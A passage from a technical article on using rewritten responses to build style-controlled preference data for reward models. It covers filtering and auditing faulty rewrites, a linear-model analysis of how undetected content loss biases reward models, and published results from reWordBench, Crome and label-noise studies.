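One threshold may not suit every document length, since longer documents have more places for an error. When *CARE* set thresholds on short documents and applied them to long ones, one of five datasets exceeded the 15% target, at 17.5%. Thresholds also need resetting when the writing model changes. On one dataset, the recalibrated system flagged 13.7% of summary sentences from Llama 3.3 and 62.0% of those from GPT-5.

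A strict threshold is usually right for a pair labelled a tie, because a wrongly accepted rewrite trains the reward model on a false label, and a wrongly rejected one is easy to replace. Strictness becomes harmful when the pipeline starts to lose whole categories of response.

### Discarding, regenerating and downweighting

Discarding a failed rewrite is simplest and usually safest. Regenerating it keeps more of the source responses, but the limit on attempts must be low enough to exclude the responses that are hardest to rewrite. For some of their automatic transformations, Wu and colleagues resample until the similarity score is high enough and give up after ten attempts. They say they rarely have to give up, but ten attempts would be too many for a content check.

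Downweighting keeps the failed pairs but reduces their influence on the loss. In the filter example, giving the 1,250 rejected rewrites a weight of 0.2 would add the equivalent of 160 faulty pairs and 90 sound ones. The faulty share of the total weight would rise from 2.3% to 4.0%. Downweighting is hard to justify for ties, because the label is still false at a smaller weight. It makes more sense in DynaCF, where the weight applies to the original pair.

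Repairing a rewrite can save a useful pair. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, human validators correct each faulty paraphrase, and the dataset marks the corrected ones. Correcting by hand is too slow for 100,000 pairs, but it could work for a category that the filter would otherwise remove. Failures that only one check flags may be the best ones to send to a person. In the cardiology study, 56.4% of items flagged in all four versions of the experiment were true errors, compared with 26.0% of those flagged in only one.

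A program could also restore the original wording of a failed sentence and keep the rest of the rewrite. Results from *CARE* suggest that working by sentence wastes much less text than rejecting whole rewrites. Rejecting whole summaries based on their weakest sentence discarded 28% to 84% of them, depending on the dataset, including 6% to 73% of those with no unsupported sentence. Checking sentences individually gave the same type of guarantee and flagged only 8% to 24% of sentences. A restored sentence keeps its old style, so the model learns a little less from the pair, and the repaired text still needs checking for repetition and lost references.

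### How filtering skews the data

Long responses have more sentences that a rewriter can damage or a check can wrongly reject. If each sentence has a 2% chance of causing a rejection for either reason, a five-sentence response passes 90% of the time and a 40-sentence response passes 45% of the time. A dataset that began with equal numbers of five-sentence and 40-sentence responses would end up with about two-thirds short ones.

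Answers full of conditions, quantities and exceptions fail the check more often than simple ones, so the accepted pairs will underrepresent the answers in which a small change of content matters most. A strict filter can also favour rewrites that barely change the original.

The residual error rate doesn't reveal any of this, and may look better because the difficult responses are gone. A developer should therefore report acceptance rates by length, topic and target attribute, and compare the accepted pairs with the original data. To correct an imbalance, the developer can generate more pairs in the depleted categories or weight each accepted pair by 1 divided by its category's acceptance rate, which would give the long responses in this example about twice the weight of the short ones. Weighting restores the balance but also increases the effect of any errors among the long pairs, so those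 need the largest audit sample.

### Audits in published work

Published audits of rewrites are mostly small. The audit in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* covered 40 paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues mention only small-scale manual checks. Kim and colleagues do not report their filter's accuracy on human-checked pairs.

Human audits outside preference data aren't much better. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, authors who were fluent or native speakers read 20 paraphrases in each language. Even finding no errors in 20 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. *German4All* (2025) has more than 125,000 pairs of texts at different reading levels. Sixteen people evaluated 75 of them, and agreement in one group of evaluators seemed very low. Those 75 pairs came from only 15 original texts, so they provide less information than 75 independent pairs.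 A model judge then evaluated the full dataset, which increased coverage but added the judge's own errors.

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited online workers to record preferences on test pairs, but did not have them check the training rewrites. These workers could have done a proper content audit, since they were experienced, were asked for a written reason with every choice, and were each allowed at most three judgements per study.

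Their training sets had only 500 to 1,000 rewrites per attribute, 4,000 in total. At the $1 they paid per judgement, two readings of every training rewrite would have cost about $8,000 before platform fees, and two readings of a random sample of 300 would have cost $600.

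## What undetected changes teach the reward model

The harm from faulty rewrites depends on how many reach the training data and on whether the errors correlate with style. If the rewriter tends to drop warnings when it shortens answers, and the developer labels the short versions as ties, the reward model learns to score short answers higher and to give warnings less weight. If errors are equally common in short and long versions, the reward model still learns to give content less weight, but it learns no new preference for either length.

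### Faulty ties in a linear model

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of a response:

score = a × content + b × style

Content is the number of useful details. Style is 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one, and the developer wants b to be zero. Each tied pair contains a long original and its shortened version. In a fraction e of the pairs, the shortened version has lost d details, and no check caught the loss.

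The shortened version's score minus the original's is b in a sound pair and b − ad in a faulty one. Training tries to shrink the average squared gap:

(1 − e)b² + e(b − ad)²

For a fixed a, this is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero:

2(1 − e)b + 2e(b − ad) = 0, so b = e × d × a

The reward model gives short answers a bonus equal to the average value of the content they lose. If 5% of the short versions lose two details each, the bonus is a tenth of the value of one detail.

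When gaps are small, the tie loss is about log 2 + Δ²/8, so the squared gap is a fair substitute for it. When gaps are large, the tie loss rises more slowly than the squared gap, so the real bonus would be somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

Putting the best b back into the average leaves a penalty that no style bonus can remove:

a²d²e(1 − e)

The only way to reduce it is to lower a, which gives content less weight. Ordinary preference pairs push a up. Suppose that they would set a to 1 on their own, that they add a loss of (1 − a)² when a differs from 1, and that they don't constrain b. If the ties count as much as these pairs, a settles at 1 / (1 + d²e(1 − e)). The table gives the results when each faulty version loses two details. The last column is for errors that are equally common in both styles.

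| Share of faulty ties | Weight on content | Bonus for short style | Weight on content, errors on both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 2.3% | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The 2.3% row matches the residual error rate in the earlier filtering example. At that rate, the bonus is too small to reverse a comparison between answers that differ by a whole detail. The lower weight on content may matter more, because a real reward model also responds to features that these ties don't affect, such as flattery, and those features have more influence when content has less weight.

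A real model also has separate weights for different kinds of content. If the rewriter nearly always drops warnings, most of the damage should affect the weight for warnings, and accuracy on a general test might hardly change.

### Errors unrelated to style

The last column of the table covers formatting instead of length. A developer turns half of the responses from prose into lists and the other half from lists into prose, and both kinds of rewrite lose details equally often. Details are then missing from the list in half of the faulty pairs and from the prose in the other half. The gap is b − ad in one case and b + ad in the other, so the penalty is lowest when b is zero. The remaining penalty is a²d²e, which is slightly more than before, and training can again reduce it only by lowering a.

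Random errors don't automatically cancel out. If every rewrite turns prose into a list, even random omissions always leave the list with less content, and the reward model learns to give lists a bonus. The developer also has to vary the direction of the rewriting, turning some lists into prose.

Making some rewrites shorter and others longer doesn't prevent a length bias, because the shorter text has less content whether the rewrite dropped content or added it. Labelling these pairs as ties teaches the reward model to favour short text. If the original data favoured long text, the two biases may partly cancel, but the reward model still gives less weight to content.

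A developer who tests the reward model on new pairs from the same rewriter could easily miss this. With b = eda, the average gap on those pairs is exactly zero, so style appears to have no effect on the model's scores. The bonus shows up only on pairs whose content is the same, so the developer needs pairs that people have checked.

### Wrong labels on inherited comparisons

Inherited labels can be worked out in a similar way. If a share ε of them is wrong, regardless of the pair, a true preference p appears in the data as:

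p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a response that is truly preferred with probability 0.90 appears to be preferred with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The Bradley–Terry score gap is the log-odds of this probability, log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

| True preference | Apparent preference | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
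| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The order of the responses survives, but the clearest preferences shrink the most.

A residual error rate of 2.3% would do much less damage than this, because an inherited win becomes false only if the lost detail makes the rewrite worse than the other response. If that happens in about half of the faulty pairs, roughly 1% of labels are wrong and the gap of 2.20 falls only to 2.11.

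If a developer knows the rate of wrong labels, a corrected loss can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, gives the version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the formula counts the ordinary loss 1.125 times and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. It assumes the same error rate for every pair, which is a poor assumption for rewrites. Suppose half of the data are shortened winners with 20% wrong labels, and the other half are untouched originals with none. Correcting every pair at the average rate of 10% undercorrects the shortened winners, where a true preference of 0.90 comes out as 0.80, and overcorrects the originals, where it comes out as 1.00.

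Even without rewriting, errors in preference data are often more frequent for some kinds of examples than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label as depending on the content of the two responses and the relation between them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

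### When a losing rewrite gains useful facts

Similar arithmetic shows the effect of an improvement in a rewrite that is supposed to lose. If each useful detail is worth one point, a plain chosen answer with one more detail than a rejected answer that has acquired jargon leads by one point. For the reward model to give the chosen answer a 0.90 chance of winning, the score gap must be 2.20, so the jargon must lower the rejected answer's score by 1.20 points.

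If the rewriter also added two useful details, the chosen answer would have one fewer than the rejected answer, and the penalty for jargon would have to be 3.20 points to produce the same probability. A model with a penalty that large would prefer a plain answer to a technical one with three more useful details. Training can also fit the pair by giving details less weight, so it will probably do some of both.

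If the rewriter had instead removed two facts, the chosen answer would lead by three details and have a 0.95 chance of winning even without a jargon penalty. The reward model would learn very little about jargon from such a pair, but the pair would do no harm.

### The nearest controlled test

No published experiment seems to have trained reward models on rewrites with a controlled share of content errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies image generators. When an image doesn't match its prompt, a second model, the critic, rewrites the prompt to make the missing requirement explicit, and the generator learns from the new prompt. In one case the prompt specified four brown monkeys and the image showed three. The critic's rewrite kept the number four but added a mossy log and golden sunset light. The paper's default critic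 added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of its revisions.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues fill in the critic's description twice, once with the right number of monkeys and once with the wrong number, and train on the difference. The log and the sunset appear in both versions and largely cancel. To find out what these additions do, the researchers then put them back at different strengths, using a critic instructed to add sunset light to every scene.

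| Strength of the additions | Images with a sunset | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.2% | 19.6 |
| 0 | 2.4% | 30.2 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 28.2 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 23.6 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 16.0 |

In a separate test, they replaced some of the critic's comments with randomly chosen comments about other images. The match score fell from 30.9 to 30.4 with 25% replaced, and to 28.4 with 50% replaced. The share of images with the critic's habits did not change. As the linear model predicts, random errors only made the training less effective, while consistent errors produced a habit.

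The sunset critic is an extreme case, since it made the same addition every time. The default critic mentioned warm light in only 4.5% of its revisions, yet sunsets appeared in 25.9% of the images at strength 2. That figure comes from a single run, and the method trains the generator in rounds, so each round can add to the bias from the last. A reward model trained once wouldn't compound its errors this way, though a language model trained against its scores might. The result is good evidence that the kind of error matters, but it can't establish a safe error rate for preference data.

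### Label noise in reward models

Experiments that deliberately corrupt preference labels are more relevant, although they swap labels instead of altering texts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) trained reward models on a standard dataset of human preferences after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. For an 86-million-parameter model, the average score gap between better and worse responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it halved at 33%. The formula for inherited labels predicts halving at 19% for a true preference of 0.90 and at 25% for nearly even pairs, so its estimates are about the right size.

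Accuracy was much less sensitive. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, because most pairs stay in the right order when their score gaps shrink. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice the swapped labels.

Other work also finds that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average RewardBench score of 84.3% with clean labels and 75.7% with half of them replaced at random. A random label is correct about half the time, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions, and the results followed the same scaling trend slightly less closely.

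These results are reassuring about random slips but less so about rewriting errors, which don't fall on random pairs. A rewriting error is most likely to reverse a label when the two responses are close, since losing one detail is then enough. Wenbin Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the training signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, 40% of preferences changed direction after the close pairs were swapped, compared with 23% after the clear ones were.

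Label noise can also strengthen the biases that style pairs are meant to remove. In the same experiments, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half the labels removes all information about which response is better, so the model relied more on length. Noise in a dataset of style pairs could have a similar effect if it makes the content signal too weak to outweigh those biases.

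Some errors may be harmless or even useful. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) argues that in text classification, a crude generator that inserts content matching the new label, whatever the rest of the document is about, can weaken a misleading link between the label and that other text. This depends on the inserted content agreeing with its label. The tied pair with the missing warning doesn't meet that condition, because its label marks a real difference as irrelevant.

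### The paraphrase penalty in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues, the reWordBench researchers, trained a reward model on exactly the kind of data at issue here. Llama 3 70B paraphrased the responses in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, with only small manual checks of the results. The training loss adds a penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase ỹ differently:

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

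Here s is the human rating and α is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 10.

They tested the model on RewardBench and on versions of the same items with changes such as typos, added quotation marks and different answer formats. The last column shows the accuracy lost when the only change was a paraphrase.

| Category | Training | Original items | Altered items | Drop | Drop on paraphrases |
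|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

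The penalty made the reward model more robust to many changes that were not in its training data. On safety, though, part of the smaller drop in accuracy comes from a lower starting accuracy, since accuracy on the altered items fell as well. The penalty also did little for performance on paraphrases in Chat Hard and made it slightly worse in Reasoning, which is odd because the method trains on paraphrases.

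Accuracy on the original items fell in every category, most on Safety and Chat Hard. Faulty paraphrases could produce this pattern. Chat Hard contains pairs that differ subtly, and a model that gives content less weight should do worst on those. A stronger penalty would also magnify the effect of a small error rate. Suppose 2.25% of paraphrases are faulty, the share that GPT-5 mini flagged in the UltraFeedback experiment, and each loses content equal to one standard deviation across ordinary responses. In the linear model, a penalty of strength 1 would lower the weight on content by about 2%, and one of strength 10 by about 18%.

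However, several other causes could explain the same figures. The version trained on the paraphrases as extra rated examples, without the penalty, scored 67.5% on the original Chat Hard items and 79.8% on Safety, so most of the decline appears as soon as the paraphrases enter the data. Faulty paraphrases might be responsible, but the decline might also occur because half of the responses now sound like Llama. Some of the standard model's accuracy may also have come from style cues that happened to favour the right answer, and the penalty is meant to remove those cues. HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety, so a change in that category is especially hard to interpret.

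Separating these causes would require training a second model on paraphrases that people had checked, with everything else the same. Wu and colleagues did not run that comparison.

The penalised model was still more useful in practice. When it chose the best of 64 responses or the responses for further training, its choices beat the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. By this measure, the benefit was larger than any harm from faulty paraphrases. However, the judge in these comparisons, Llama 3 70B, also wrote the paraphrases, so it could share some of their mistakes.

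### Paraphrased and other ties in Crome

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison between ties that depend on a rewriter and ties that don't. All versions of Crome include pairs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash deliberately improves or damages one aspect of a response. The versions differ in the ties they add:

- Unrelated question: Crome's usual ties, which pair two existing responses with a question that neither answers.
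- Paraphrase: a response and its paraphrase.
- Aligned content: the chosen response and a rewrite of the rejected one that is supposed to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style.
- Mixed: equal numbers of unrelated-question and aligned-content ties.

The researchers warn that paraphrases can alter content, and they also doubt that paraphrases cover the variety of styles a reward model has to score in use. The table shows accuracy in percentage points relative to RRM, an earlier method that adds responses taken from other prompts.

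| Ties added | RewardBench | Chat Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Aligned content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Mixed | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The charts from Srivastava and colleagues only partly support their claim that training with any kind of tie beat training with none. On RewardBench, training with paraphrased and aligned ties scored slightly below training without ties. On reWordBench, training with unrelated-question ties scored slightly below it.

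Paraphrased ties made almost no difference, with changes of −0.2, −0.6 and +0.7 points compared with no ties, while unrelated-question ties raised Chat Hard by 7.7 points. Rewriting errors can't affect the labels of unrelated-question ties, because a missing warning about ibuprofen doesn't make an answer any worse as a reply to a question about computer cables. The result is consistent with content errors cancelling out some of the benefit of the paraphrases. But the unrelated-question ties also pair responses that differ much more in style, and the reward model can learn little from a paraphrase that barely changes the style, even if it preserves the content perfectly. The comparison therefore favours ties without rewriting, but it doesn't show that rewriting errors are the reason.

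Another of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the synthetic data. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench. A weaker rewriter presumably makes more mistakes, but Gemma also chose which aspects of each response to improve or damage, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the errors either.

### Filters that favour difficult pairs

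Crome doesn't train on everything it generates. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, estimates the probability p that one response beats the other. Srivastava and colleagues keep a synthetic pair only if:

|p − target| > 0.2

The target is 1 or 0 for a pair with a winner and 0.5 for a tie. A tie is kept only if the baseline gives one side a probability above 0.7, and a pair with a winner only if the baseline gives that winner a probability below 0.8.

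Like selecting ties by score gap, this filter could raise the proportion of errors. Suppose 2.3% of paraphrased ties are faulty, and the baseline's preference is strong enough to pass the filter in 60% of the faulty ties and 20% of the sound ones. The pairs that pass would then be 1.4% of all ties (faulty) plus 19.5% (sound), so 6.6% of the kept pairs would be faulty, nearly three times the original rate.

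The severity depends on how strict the filter is. The conference version of the paper describes synthetic data 20 times the size of the original dataset and a final training set 3.5 times the original's size, including the original, so about one synthetic pair in eight survives. In the worst case, a filter that strict would keep every faulty pair, raising their share from 2.3% to 18%. The share would be far lower with a baseline that is barely sensitive to missing content.

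The effect also depends on the style. If the baseline gives higher scores to long answers, a shortened version that has lost a warning scores low for both its length and its content, so the filter is likely to keep the pair. If the baseline gives higher scores to lists, the points a list gains for its format may cancel those it loses for a missing warning, and the filter would then discard the faulty pair.

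Besides this filter, Crome uses a model to check that the intended aspect of a response changed. The preprint's appendix mentions further quality checks, but its only example is automated fluency scoring. A fluent rewrite that made the intended change but also dropped a warning would pass both checks. The preprint acknowledges that imperfect rewrites can introduce noise. The risk is smaller for Crome's main version than for paraphrased ties, because the main version's ties use unrelated questions, but it remains for the pairs in which a model improves or damages a response.

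*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* describes a safer procedure, in which pairs are audited before they enter the training data. Training on the audited pairs raised a small judge's average F1 score from 87.9 to 90.4. The main results compare ways of using the pairs, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the auditing.

A developer can combine the two methods by selecting the difficult pairs and checking the content of only those. If one pair in eight is selected, a check that costs eight times as much per pair fits the same budget. A developer can also use edits only for weighting, as Liu and colleagues do in DynaCF, so that a bad edit can't create a false label.

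### Detecting the damage after training

A developer who has already trained a reward model on doubtful rewrites will struggle to detect the damage with a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a method that removed a bias from one that moved the bias to another feature or overcorrected. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The damage appears only when another model starts producing responses that exploit the new scores.

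Training a model to change one behaviour can also change others. One paper demonstrates this by penalising length while training a small Llama model. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The paper also surveys 30 published methods and finds that none was reported with enough evidence to rule out unintended changes like these.

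They recommend examining responses selected by the reward model or produced by a model trained with it, and tracking several features at once. To check for rewriting errors, a developer could have the old and new reward models each choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompts, then count how many of the chosen responses omit a necessary warning or condition. If the new model's choices are shorter and omit more, faulty ties are a likely cause.

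Wenbin Wu's experiments give a reason for caution about using the reward model's own scores for this purpose. As a reward model chose from more candidates, its score for the best one kept rising, even when half its training labels had been swapped. A model trained on clean labels scored the choices of the model with swapped labels no higher than random ones.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. A developer could start with ties that people have confirmed as sound, then delete one important detail from 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of them. In one arrangement the deletions would always fall on the short version, and in the other they would fall equally on both. After training, two sets of checked pairs would separate the effects:

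- Pairs with the same content and different lengths measure the bonus for style.
- Pairs with the same length, in which one response lacks a detail, measure the weight on content.

The linear model predicts that the bonus will grow with the error rate only in the first arrangement, and that the weight on content will fall in both. Testing this with four error rates, two arrangements and three runs of each combination would mean training 24 reward models. Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of training a 9-billion-parameter reward model at about $300, so the total would be about $7,200.
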